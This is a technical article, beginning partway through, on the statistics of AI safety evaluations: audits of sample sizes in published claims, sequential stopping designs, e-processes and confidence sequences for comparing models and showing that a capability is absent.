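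Ten of the 11 had enough items. The exception was the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, which used 1,838 items but needed 2,010. That result is uncertain because no source had reported how often its two models disagreed, so Singh borrowed a discordance rate of 13% from similar comparisons. If the GPTQ paper's rate was below 11.9%, it had enough items, and 44% of the comparisons he took the figure from had rates below that.

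Adding the 39% that Singh's formula leaves out raises the requirement for the GPTQ paper to about 2,790 items, so the paper falls further short. The other ten papers still have enough items. They met the requirement when Singh varied the margin between 1 and 3 points, and a 1-point margin requires four times as many items as a 2-point one.

The margin is the weak part of the audit, as Singh acknowledges. None of the 16 sources had stated how much worse a compressed model could be and still count as equivalent, so he had to choose a figure, and the two points he chose is generous. In a collection of recent compressed models from one vendor, accuracy typically changed by only 0.9 points, so an evaluation large enough for a 2-point margin may be too small to confirm the much smaller loss that a word like "negligible" suggests. On a safety test where the original model fails 1% of requests, a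 2-point margin would allow the failure rate to triple.

The count also depended on the choice of margin. Singh first counted one claim out of 12. He then reread his protocol as setting each source's margin at its own largest reported change, which raised the count to five. He excluded one claim, and the count stood at four for ten days. He later withdrew that reading because a result that a source happened to obtain is not a standard it had set, and the count returned to one.

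In the same study, Singh compared compressed models with their originals on 1,707 combinations of model and task. In 71% of them, the results showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference, so they were inconclusive. This is compatible with the more favorable figure for published claims because many of the 1,707 combinations use small pieces of a benchmark, such as one school subject with 198 questions, while a published claim usually draws on more data. How often comparisons look too small therefore depends partly on whether the auditor counts claims or individual tests. Both figures concern accuracy on general benchmarks and do not carry over to refusals of harmful requests.

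### Results without error bars or sample sizes

The figure people quote most often about poor statistics in AI evaluation is 16%. Arawjo writes that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers "report any statistics". The number comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Its count was narrower than Arawjo's description, covering only the 16.0% of papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

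Bean and colleagues found their papers by searching 46,114 conference articles for keywords, narrowing the list with a language model and having 29 experts read what remained. Classifying the papers took judgement, and when a second expert reviewed 46 of them, agreement across all the questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true figure could therefore differ by a few points, but it is unlikely that most of the papers had error bars that the reviewers missed.

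The other 84% are papers that reported no uncertainty, which is a different fault from having too few items. Some of those benchmarks contain thousands of questions. Only 8.1% of the 445 measured alignment, and a paper that introduces a benchmark usually aims to show that the benchmark is useful, not that one model is safer than another. Bean and colleagues also found that 17.1% of the papers chose any of their items at random. For the rest, error bars would have helped, but readers would still have had to trust that the items represented anything beyond the benchmark.

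Developers' own safety documents may omit even the exact numbers of tests and harmful results. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one measurement for which the developer gave both numbers. None of the nine described how strongly failures were correlated among related prompts.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, one of the documents Kaur cites, reports that four of 328 prompts produced at least one response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of such prompts. The evaluators drew five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so a reader cannot estimate how often a user would receive one.

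Singh had the same problem. Four of his 16 eligible claims lacked something he needed for the calculation, such as a sample size or the original model's score, and a fifth used a graded measure that his method could not handle. In two of the most cited sources, the main evidence was a chart without readable numbers.

### Stopping that nobody discloses

None of these audits measured how often AI evaluators stop because they like the result. A final score looks the same whether the evaluator fixed the number of items in advance or kept checking, so auditors cannot detect peeking from published papers. The strongest evidence from another field, the study of 2,101 commercial web experiments, relied on a platform's daily records. An audit of AI evaluations would need similar logs, or plans that evaluators registered before they began.

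Independent replication could expose some false results without such logs, but it seems to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Only one person reviewed the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite such evidence could be as high as 28%.

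A small sample is not evidence of peeking. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began and their analysis plan before they knew which group each participant was in. They disclosed that they had lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial ended but before they learned the group assignments. Their main comparison had too little power, which readers can tell because the researchers reported both the completion rates they had planned for and the actual rates.

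### Why there is no overall percentage

The audits support the conclusion that if a model fails about 1% of the time, the common public sets of harmful requests are too small to show that another model has halved that rate. They do not support any estimate of the share of safety claims that rest on comparisons that are too small. Estimating that share would require a list of claims chosen without knowledge of the results, with the number of items, the number of discordant pairs and the smallest important difference for each.

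Excluding the claims that lack this information would not solve the problem, because those claims may be stronger or weaker than the rest. The o1 comparison was stronger than it looked from outside because of the internal data behind it. Other developers may omit their sample sizes because they are embarrassingly small. A percentage based only on complete reports would mostly describe the developers who report carefully.

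## Planning a fixed number of looks

An evaluator who wants to check results early can plan the looks and demand stronger evidence at each one than a single test would require. In a *group-sequential design*, the evaluator fixes the maximum number of items, the number of looks and a threshold for each look before the run begins. The run ends at the first look where the test statistic reaches that look's threshold, or at the maximum number of items if it never does.

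For A and B, the test statistic is the difference between the two discordant counts divided by the square root of their total, as in McNemar's test. A single test at the 5% level uses a threshold of 1.96, but three looks need higher thresholds to keep the overall level at 5%.

### How to calculate the thresholds

The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among three looks, which gives a threshold of 2.39 at each. This is stricter than necessary because later looks reuse earlier data. With equally spaced looks, the correlation is 0.71 between the first and second statistics, 0.58 between the first and third, and 0.82 between the second and third. If the models are equally safe and the counts are large, these correlations determine the joint distribution of the three statistics.

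A computer can then follow the random walks from look to look. It starts with the distribution at the first look, removes the walks outside the threshold, adds the next batch of data to the rest, and repeats. The total share of walks removed is the overall false-positive rate, and the computer adjusts the thresholds until that rate is 5%.

Many sets of thresholds give that total. Pocock used the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming made early stopping very hard and kept the final threshold close to 1.96. The table gives both sets for three equally spaced looks, with the equivalent two-sided p-values in brackets.

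| Share of data collected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.289 (0.0221) | 3.471 (0.0005) |
| Two thirds | 2.289 (0.0221) | 2.454 (0.0141) |
| All | 2.289 (0.0221) | 2.004 (0.0451) |

The O'Brien–Fleming threshold at look k is 2.004 × √(3/k). This means that the counter, which goes up when only A fails and down when only B fails, has to reach the same height at every look. Few runs reach that height at the early looks.

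Both designs need a larger maximum number of requests than a single test with the same power. The single test needs 219 requests to detect a 7.5-point gap with 80% power at the discordance rate of A and B. The table compares it with the two designs, using the normal approximation.

| | Fixed test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum requests | 219 | 256 | 223 |
| Average if B is 7.5 points safer | 219 | 179 | 187 |
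| Average if A and B are equally safe | 219 | 250 | 222 |
| Chance of stopping at the first look if B is 7.5 points safer | – | 29% | 3% |

Pocock's design needs fewer requests on average than a fixed test when the difference is real, but 31 more when there is none. O'Brien and Fleming's design needs 32 fewer on average when B is safer, nearly as large a reduction as Pocock's, and only four more than a fixed test if it runs to the end without stopping. Most safety comparisons should probably use O'Brien and Fleming's design.

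More looks cost more. With ten, Pocock's threshold rises to 2.555, while the final O'Brien–Fleming threshold rises only to 2.087.

### A and B have too few discordant pairs

The normal statistics comparing A and B are 1.89 after 40 requests, 2.50 after 80 and 2.07 after 120. The value at 80 exceeds both designs' thresholds for that look, 2.289 and 2.454, so an evaluator using either design would stop there and declare B safer.

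Using exact p-values changes the result: an evaluator would not declare a difference at any look under either design. At 80 requests, the exact p-value is 0.0225, just above Pocock's threshold of 0.0221 and well above O'Brien and Fleming's 0.0141. At 120 requests, it is 0.064, which is above both final thresholds.

The thresholds come from the normal curve, which describes 7, 13 or 19 coin tosses poorly. With so few tosses, we can count every possible sequence to see how often each rule would actually give a false positive.

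| Rule | Splits needed after 7, 13 and 19 discordant pairs | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock, normal statistic | 7–0, 11–2, 15–4 | 4.2% |
| O'Brien–Fleming, normal statistic | none, 11–2, 14–5 | 7.0% |
| Pocock, exact p-value | 7–0, 12–1, 15–4 | 3.2% |
| O'Brien–Fleming, exact p-value | none, 12–1, 15–4 | 2.0% |

Applying the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds to the normal statistic pushes the false-positive rate above the 5% limit, even though these thresholds look more cautious. The excess comes mainly from the last look. A single test that counts a 14–5 split as significant has a false-positive rate of 6.4%, so no valid two-sided rule can accept that split after 19 pairs. Exact p-values keep the rate within the limit but leave much of the permitted 5% unused.

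The splits in the first row happen to match those an uncorrected exact test at the 5% level requires, so the 4.2% rate is the same as for three uncorrected looks.

It is better to choose the splits directly, by counting sequences to bring the total as close to 5% as possible without exceeding it. The rule in the first row passes this check, so an evaluator who had committed to it could have stopped at 80 requests and validly declared B safer. An evaluator who had committed to an exact version of the O'Brien–Fleming rule would have gone on to 120 and found no significant difference. Both rules are valid, but an evaluator can't validly choose between them after seeing the 11–2 split.

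### Counting progress in discordant pairs

A test based on discordant pairs gains information only when the models disagree. After 40 of 120 requests, A and B had produced 7 of their eventual 19 discordant pairs, so the evaluator had 37% of the information with a third of the requests complete. The mismatch could be much larger if the models disagreed mostly on one type of request and the evaluator had not shuffled the requests.

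One remedy is to schedule looks by the number of discordant pairs. The fixed test for a 7.5-point gap needs about 35 pairs, so the evaluator could plan looks after 12, 24 and 36. Under an exact rule in the style of O'Brien and Fleming, the evaluator could not stop at 12, would stop at 24 if the split were at least 19–5, and would declare a difference at 36 if it were at least 25–11. The rule's false-positive rate is 3.1%. If B is 7.5 points safer, the rule has about 79% power and a 37% chance of stopping at 24.

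Reaching 36 discordant pairs would take about 227 requests on average at the rate seen so far. It would take far more if the models disagreed less often, so the plan also needs a limit on requests.

### Looks at unplanned times

Looks often don't happen on schedule because a server fails, a batch finishes overnight, or human graders take longer than expected. Lan and DeMets's method, *alpha spending*, replaces the list of thresholds with a curve that gives the total false-positive rate allowed up to each point in the run. At each look, the evaluator works out how much information has arrived, reads the allowed total from the curve, subtracts what earlier looks have used, and calculates the threshold that uses the remainder.

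If t is the share of the planned information collected so far, two common curves for a two-sided 5% test are

Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 4 × (1 − Φ(2.241 ÷ √t))

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. Both reach 5% at t = 1.

| Information collected | Pocock type, total spent | O'Brien–Fleming type, total spent |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.3% | 0.02% |
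| One half | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Two thirds | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Suppose the evaluator planned to look first a third of the way through but could only check the results halfway through. The threshold at that look would be 2.16 for the Pocock type and 2.96 for the O'Brien–Fleming type. The evaluator doesn't need to predict when later looks will happen, because each threshold depends only on the looks so far. For small counts, the evaluator can use the same curve and calculate the splits exactly.

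The timing still must not depend on which model is ahead. An evaluator who sees a statistic of 2.2, just short of the threshold, and schedules another look five requests later violates the condition behind the guarantee. The evaluator must also decide what counts as 100% of the information. If the run reaches its request limit with fewer discordant pairs than planned, the evaluator can treat that look as the last one and spend all the remaining error probability, as long as the result did not influence the decision to stop.

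### Giving up early

A *futility rule* ends a run that is unlikely to show an improvement. Evaluators who test many candidate models may save more testing this way than by stopping early for success, because many candidates turn out no better than the current version.

One possible plan has a final test and an option to stop for futility halfway. Without the futility rule, the test has 80% power and a 2.5% chance of a false claim that B is safer when the models are equally safe. (False claims that A is safer make up the other half of the usual 5%.) The table shows two possible futility rules, calculated with the normal approximation.

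| Stop halfway if B's statistic is below | Equally safe models: share of runs stopped | Power | False claims that B is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No futility rule | 0% | 80% | 2.5% |
| 0, meaning that B is behind | 50% | 79.7% | 2.47% |
| 1 | 84% | 73.6% | 2.0% |

The lenient rule is well worth using because it halves the length of half the pointless runs and lowers power by only 0.3 percentage points. Adding about two requests to a plan for 219 would restore that power. The strict rule loses more power. Restoring it to 80% raises the maximum from 219 to about 256 requests, although comparisons of equally safe models would then use only about 150 on average.

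If the rule is *binding*, the evaluator must obey it, and can therefore lower the final threshold until the chance of falsely declaring B safer is back at 2.5%. With the strict rule, the final threshold falls from 1.96 to about 1.85. But if the evaluator then ignored the rule and carried on, that chance would rise to 3.2%.

With a *non-binding* rule, the final threshold stays at 1.96, so ignoring the rule cannot push the false positive rate above the limit. A non-binding rule is usually worth the small loss of power, because a developer who has spent months on B will find reasons to continue past a disappointing look. An outsider can also rarely check whether the evaluator would have stopped.

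A futility rule suits a developer who will keep model A unless model B is shown to be safer. If the developer will release B anyway, the rule stops the collection of data that could have shown B to be worse.

### Valid stopping still exaggerates the effect

Strict thresholds limit false positives, but a comparison that stops early can still exaggerate a real difference. The early-stopped comparisons of A and B showed an average gap of 14 points, when the true gap was about 8. The gap was inflated because these comparisons stopped at splits of 7–0 or 11–2. Pocock's thresholds require the same splits, so a valid design would have exaggerated the gap just as much.

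Medical trials show how large this effect can be. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 that did not, on the same 63 medical questions. The relative risk, which is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early as in the others. If the trials that did not stop early found that a treatment cut bad outcomes by 20%, the ones that did would typically report a cut of 43%.

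The exaggeration was greatest in small trials, with a ratio of 0.37 for early-stopped trials with fewer than 200 outcome events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for larger ones. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events. Of the 69 early-stopped trials that had a rule, 22 used O'Brien and Fleming's and six used Pocock's.

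Statisticians objected strongly in a set of letters, *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor argued that the comparison sorted trials by their results. Trials stop early because their results look good, so the early-stopped group was bound to look better, as if a researcher had moved patients who had recovered into the treatment group. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that bias is a property of a whole procedure, including the runs that don't stop early, and that leaving out the early-stopped trials would distort an average.

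The objection is right about the procedure as a whole. In the example of A and B, comparing the runs that stop early with those that continue makes the exaggeration look more than twofold, but the average over all runs is 9.1 points, only 1.2 too high. In their reply to the letters, Bassler and colleagues pointed to a second comparison they had made, between the early-stopped trials and all the trials together. That ratio was 0.85, a smaller but still considerable discrepancy.

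The overall bias can also be larger than the critics suggest. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* simulated a treatment with a true odds ratio of 0.79, where 1 means no effect. In group-sequential designs with nine interim looks, the estimates averaged about 0.70. A developer deciding whether to release B usually has one early-stopped result and no completed runs to balance it, so the 14 matters more than the 9.1 for that decision.

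A stricter threshold does little to reduce the exaggeration of benefits in trials that stop early. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with one interim look and an O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 2.782. They assumed that half of all treatments had no effect and that most of the rest had modest benefits. Among trials that stopped, the true reduction in risk was about two thirds of the reported one. The typical exaggeration was 15.7 percentage points with a threshold of 2 and 14.5 with a threshold of 3.

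The exaggeration depended on the number of events. Liu and Garrison found that it took about 250 events to keep it below 5 points, whether or not the trial stopped early. That number depends on their assumptions about medical treatments and does not apply directly to AI. But A and B together failed only 35 times in 120 requests, so any early estimate of the gap between them is suspect.

Runs that don't stop early understate the effect on average, because the runs with the most favourable early results have already stopped. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* cites an estimate that adequately powered trials with one look halfway through understate the effect by about 10% to 20% if they continue to the end. It also notes that trials stopped for futility can understate the effect substantially.

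### Adjusting the estimate

A *median-unbiased* estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. After a stop at 11–2, it is the true gap at which half of all runs would do at least as well for B. Any stop at the first look ranks above any stop at the second, and a run that exactly ties the observed result counts as half a run. If 13 in 80 requests are discordant, the estimate is about 10.6 points, compared with the raw 11.25.

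This adjustment is small because it corrects the procedure's typical error across all runs. It does not remove the much larger exaggeration among runs that stopped. No formula could remove that exaggeration well here, because 11–2 is the weakest result that could have stopped the run in B's favour at 80 requests. Once we account for the fact that the run stopped, the result gives very little information about the size of the true gap.

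The evaluator should also widen the confidence interval to allow for the three looks. With Pocock's threshold, the standard error is multiplied by 2.289 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval at 80 requests from 2.8–19.7 points to 1.3–21.2. The normal approximation is still rough for so few pairs.

*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing the estimation method before the trial starts, because different methods can give noticeably different answers on the same data. It prefers unbiased or bias-reduced estimates where these exist, but found that trials rarely report them. It also quotes a US Food and Drug Administration warning that the bias can extend to any outcome correlated with the one that triggered the stop. If an evaluator stops because model B refuses more harmful requests, a score for how harmful its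 answers were would probably look too good as well.

AI evaluators can finish a run after making the decision, which doctors often cannot do. If B crosses a valid threshold at 80 requests, the developer can switch to B immediately and still send the remaining 40. The early look is enough to conclude that there is a difference, and the full run gives a better estimate of its size. The developer still sends every planned request but can act sooner. If the evaluator always finishes the run and reports the final estimate whether or not it favors B, early stopping does not bias that estimate.

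The medical guidance on this is still changing. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates the rules of drug regulators, endorsed the E20 draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), in June 2025. The FDA marks the draft "not for implementation". The ICH assembly of June 2026 finalized guidance on good clinical practice instead, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, so the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs still applied in mid-2026. AI evaluators have no equivalent guidance and are not required to follow the medical guidance.

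### Group-sequential testing on a leaderboard

In a paper presented in July 2026, Arviv and colleagues tried Pocock's method on published results from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used about 14,400 items from six datasets. The procedure started with 600 items, added more in batches of 100, and stopped when it could distinguish two models.

In a comparison of 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the top 50, the adaptive procedure separated 76% of the pairs at 95% confidence, while a fixed test of 1,200 items separated 55%. The paper concludes that picking a fixed sample size is risky because the evaluator may not notice that it was too small.

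The comparison does not show that looking repeatedly makes a test more powerful. The adaptive procedure could continue through all 14,400 items, twelve times as many as the fixed test used, so it could detect gaps roughly 3.5 times smaller. The two arms also used different tests, and the fixed arm used a bootstrap. A single test on the full benchmark would probably separate at least as many pairs as the adaptive procedure, because it would not need a stricter threshold. A fixed test using the adaptive procedure's average number of items would be a fairer baseline, but the paper does not report one.

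The number of items saved is better evidence for the method. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the procedure usually needed no more than 40% of the benchmark. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically used all of it. In another experiment, the evaluator wanted to know whether a new model beat the current one by at least 2 points, and could stop once the answer was clearly yes or such a gain looked unlikely. Across 100 random pairs, this took 63% of the items on average. An evaluator rarely knows in advance how large a gap will be, and a sequential test adjusts the number of items to the gap.

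The published formula for the test statistic may also be wrong. It divides the difference between two models' scores by √(σ² ÷ N), where σ² is a "pooled variance" and N is the number of items. A pooled variance normally describes the spread of one model's scores. If it means that here, the formula is right only when the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across items. With uncorrelated scores, the statistic would be 41% too large, and even a single test at the nominal 5% level would give false positives about 17% of the time. With a correlation above 0.5, the test would be too cautious. Calculating the variance from the item-by-item differences avoids the problem.

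The benchmark's overall score also gives each dataset equal weight, although the largest has more than 7,000 items and the smallest fewer than 1,000. If scores varied equally in every dataset, the full benchmark would be only as precise as one with about 8,700 items split evenly among the datasets. A formula that uses the total N would not account for this. Arviv and colleagues note that small datasets contribute most of the uncertainty, so their software may handle the weighting better than the printed formula.

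They also acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of comparisons. This hardly matters for the headline figure. Even if the two models in every pair had been equally good, a valid 5% test would have separated only about 50 of the 1,000 pairs on average, and the procedure separated about 760. It matters more for a ranking, because comparing five equally good models two at a time, with an ordinary 5% test for each of the ten pairs, gives almost a 30% chance of declaring at least one false difference. Pocock's thresholds correct only for the number of looks at each pair, so an evaluator who ranks several models also has to correct for the number of pairs.

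## Testing after every result

A group-sequential plan allows a few looks at the results. Other sequential tests let the evaluator check after every result, and some set no limit on the length of the run. The oldest of these tests is Wald's.

### Wald's two boundaries

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* compares two specific hypotheses. For A and B, the first might be that the models are equally safe, so that half of all discordant pairs go against A, and the second that three quarters do. After each discordant pair, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the results so far are under the second hypothesis as under the first. The ratio is multiplied by 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 if only A fails and by 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 if only B fails. It stays the same after requests on which the models agree.

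The run ends when the ratio crosses one of two boundaries:

upper boundary = (1 − β) ÷ α

lower boundary = β ÷ (1 − α)

Here α is the permitted false-positive rate and β is the permitted chance of missing the difference. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the boundaries are 16 and 0.21. The evaluator declares B safer at 16 and concludes at 0.21 that B is not safer to the stated degree.

A single one-sided test needs 23 discordant pairs to detect this difference with 80% power. Wald's test needs about 12 on average if the first hypothesis is true and about 17 if the second is. If the truth lies between the two, the average is still about 20, but an individual run can last much longer. According to Snyder and colleagues, Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true.

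### A fair bet on each disagreement

The same arithmetic works without the lower boundary or a second hypothesis. Suppose a gambler who doubts that B is no better than A starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on each discordant pair. The stake grows by half if only A fails and shrinks by half if only B fails. After *a* pairs of the first kind and *b* of the second, it is

stake = 1.5ᵃ × 0.5ᵇ

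If the models are equally safe, each bet is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. If B is worse, each bet loses money on average. The stake is therefore an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when the evaluator stops.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a stake can grow large. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, or when the items run out. No bet raises the expected stake, and the stake stays fixed after stopping, so the expected final stake is still at most 1. Let p be the probability of reaching 20. Runs that reach 20 end with at least 20, and the others can't end below 0, so the expected final stake is at least 20p. Hence 20p ≤ 1, and p is at most 5%. This limit is the same for any number of items, so it also holds for a run that could go on forever.

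In the comparison of A and B, the stake is 5.7 after 40 requests, 21.6 after 80 and 9.1 after 120. An evaluator who had planned this one-sided test could declare B safer at 80 requests.

The decision stands despite the later fall to 9.1. Ville's inequality limits the probability of *ever* reaching 20, so the 5% already includes every run that reaches 20 and then falls back. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) computes a p-value by dividing 1 by the highest value so far. For A and B, that gives 0.046 at both 80 and 120 requests. But the last 40 requests weakened the evidence, so an honest report would give the final stake as well as the peak.

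The evaluator may also stop for any reason, such as running out of money or a colleague losing patience. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) adds only the condition that the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis only if the e-process has reached the threshold.

This test checks only for an improvement in B. An evaluator who would also have announced that A was safer needs a second bet in the opposite direction, splitting the 5% equally between the two bets. The threshold then rises to 40, which the stake does not reach at any of the three looks, though it may have done so between them. Five of the six discordant pairs between requests 41 and 80 went against A, and if the sixth came last, the stake stood at 43.2 just before it. In that case, an evaluator who checked after every result could have stopped there.

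### Choosing the bet

Instead of half, the gambler could stake any fraction λ between 0 and 1. The multipliers are then 1 + λ and 1 − λ. The test is valid for every such λ, but some choices make it much more powerful than others.

| Multipliers (only A fails, only B fails) | 40 requests | 80 requests | 120 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 5.7 | 21.6 | 9.1 |
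| 1.9 and 0.1 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 0.08 |
| Stake spread evenly over all λ from 0 to 1 | 4.4 | 14.9 | 4.4 |

If a share s of discordant pairs goes against A, the stake grows fastest when λ = 2s − 1. Betting half the stake (λ = 0.5) is therefore ideal when the share is 75%. The stake then typically grows by 14% per discordant pair and reaches 20 after about 23 pairs. If the true share is between 50% and 63%, B is still safer, but the same bet shrinks the stake in the long run because the losses reduce it by more than the wins increase it.

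A *mixture* avoids having to guess λ. The gambler divides the initial stake among many values of λ and adds up the results. The total is still a fair bet, and over a long run the best λ comes to account for most of it. The drawback is that most of the money starts on poor bets. For A and B, the mixture in the last row peaks at 14.9, so an evaluator who had chosen it would not have declared B safer at any of the three looks.

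Kotawala uses a mixture that also covers the possibility that A is safer. Two alternative mixtures changed the stopping times in his calibration by no more than about 8%, so the exact choice of mixture seems to matter little once the stake is spread. An evaluator who knows roughly how large an improvement to expect should probably concentrate the bets around that size.

### Intervals that stay valid

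A *confidence sequence* comes from running many such bets at once, one for every possible share s of discordant pairs going against A. Each bet is fair if its s is the true share. At any moment, the interval consists of the shares whose bets have not reached 20. With probability at least 95%, the bet on the true share never reaches 20, and every interval then contains the true share.

With a mixture spread evenly over all shares from 0 to 1, the stake against s is

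[a! b! ÷ (a + b + 1)!] ÷ [sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ]

The interval for A and B runs from 33% to almost 100% after 40 requests, 45% to 99% after 80, and 40% to 95% after 120. An ordinary exact interval calculated once, at 120, would run from 49% to 91%. The evaluator may also keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit so far, which gives 45% to 95% at the end.

These intervals concern the discordant pairs. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs an interval for a single model's score by betting against each possible average on a fixed set of questions. The method uses older models' records to predict which questions will be most informative, and the interval remains valid even if the predictions are bad. But a question that the procedure rarely selects gets a large weight when it does come up, so the bets have to be small enough to limit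 the possible loss. On some of the paper's datasets, picking questions uniformly at random narrowed the interval faster than the more sophisticated rules did.

In *CELEUS*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues also choose informative questions and predict the results on the rest. Their method reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than the alternatives they tried. Like Hsu and Shekhar's intervals, theirs describe one model's score, not the difference between two models.

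### Comparing robot controllers

STEP, a method for comparing robot control programs that Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires the researcher to set a maximum number of trials instead of allowing testing to continue indefinitely. Before the first trial, a computer goes through every possible tally of successes for the two programs. It selects the tallies at which to stop, working forward from the first trial and using up the permitted false-positive rate in equal portions. The calculation covers every success rate that two equally good programs might share.

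STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Across three simulated tasks, it needed a total of 392 trials of each program, compared with 554 for an e-process method and 578 for an older approximate method. A fixed plan had allowed 1,500. The e-process was faster in one comparison, which ran a single program under familiar and unfamiliar starting conditions. The program succeeded 80% of the time under familiar conditions and 28% under unfamiliar ones. The e-process needed 7 trials of each condition to detect the difference, and STEP needed 8 to 13, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Another program succeeded 68% of the time when distracting objects were rarer and 59% when they were more common. No method reached a decision in 100 trials for that comparison, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that a maximum of about 500 would have been necessary.

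STEP treats the two programs' results as independent. When language models have answered the same items, this loses the benefit of pairing, so a test on the discordant pairs is usually better.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called N-SCORE that accepts partial credit. After every pair of trials, it multiplies the stake by 1 + ξ × (new program's score − old program's score). With pass/fail scores and ξ fixed at 0.5, this is the same as the earlier bet on A and B. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as it goes, using only the earlier trials.

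The paper reports using up to 70% fewer trials than fixed designs and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that score only success or failure. Most of the reduction comes from giving partial credit. On five simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 trials, N-SCORE used 598 trials with partial credit, and an older betting method used 604. With pass/fail scores, N-SCORE used 1,488 and STEP used 1,280. Partial credit also changes what is being compared, because a program can make more progress on average without finishing the task more often. An evaluator who graded refusals by degree of harm would likewise have to choose between using fewer trials and comparing pass rates directly.

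The paper's main theorem also misstates the guarantee by giving 5% as a limit on the probability that the null hypothesis is true after a rejection, a common misreading of a p-value. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits only the probability that the test rejects a true null hypothesis.

### Showing that a capability is absent

Sequential tests can also support the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. The null hypothesis is then that the model can do it, for example that it succeeds on at least 5% of attempts, and each failed attempt counts as evidence against that. A short run of failures is not enough to reject the null hypothesis, so evaluators do not stop testing just because no harm has appeared yet.

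Suppose the evaluator bets on a true success rate of 1%. Each failed attempt multiplies the stake by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. If every attempt fails, the stake reaches 20 after 73 attempts. One success before then raises that to 113 attempts, and a second raises it to 153.

A fixed test could use 124 attempts and allow up to two successes, which gives 87% power if the true rate is 1%. If the model never succeeds, the sequential test stops after 41% fewer attempts than that. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar figure for a version of Wald's test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability. The size of the reduction depends on which fixed test is used for comparison. An evaluator who was certain the model would never succeed could plan a fixed run of 59 attempts, which is shorter than both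 the 124-attempt test and the sequential test.

### Rankings and adaptive audits

E-processes suit leaderboards because votes keep arriving with no known end. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* presents SERPANT, which runs an e-process for each pair of models and limits the chance of making even one false ranking claim, no matter when someone checks the results. It uses past results to decide which models to compare next. The simplest way to get such a limit is to multiply the threshold by the number of pairs, so with ten pairs the stake would have to reach 200 instead of 20.

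A ranking may not exist, because people can prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) therefore aims only for the order that a sorting algorithm would produce if it were given the true winner of every pair it compared. When preferences form such a cycle, a different sorting algorithm might produce a different order.

E-processes also show clearly when there is too little evidence. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao compared four ways of running a Qwen2.5 model under time limits. The leader varied with the task and the deadline, but the largest stake in any comparison was 3.7, based on three discordant prompts out of 120. Even a gambler who bet everything each time and won all three bets would have had only 8, and no valid bet can reach 20 with fewer than five discordant prompts.

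An auditor looking for weaknesses faces a different problem, because earlier results determine which cases to try next. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that searching for hard cases does not measure average performance. They instead test whether the system meets a minimum pass rate in every group of inputs above a certain size. If it does, no choice of group gives the auditor a favourable bet, so the auditor may use any hunch to choose groups. The auditor still has to sample cases at random within a group, because even a group with a 90% pass rate contains failures that the auditor could pick out by hand.

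In one test, a language model extracted facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. If the required rate were 83%, an auditor who already suspected that category would need roughly 20 cases to show that the model fell short. The paper claims that auditors can reach conclusions from as few as 20 observations, which fits audits like this one, where the auditor already suspects where the weakness is. When Zhou, Vossler and colleagues built weaknesses into simulated systems, an auditor who knew their location needed 15 to 25 cases, and one who had to find them needed more.

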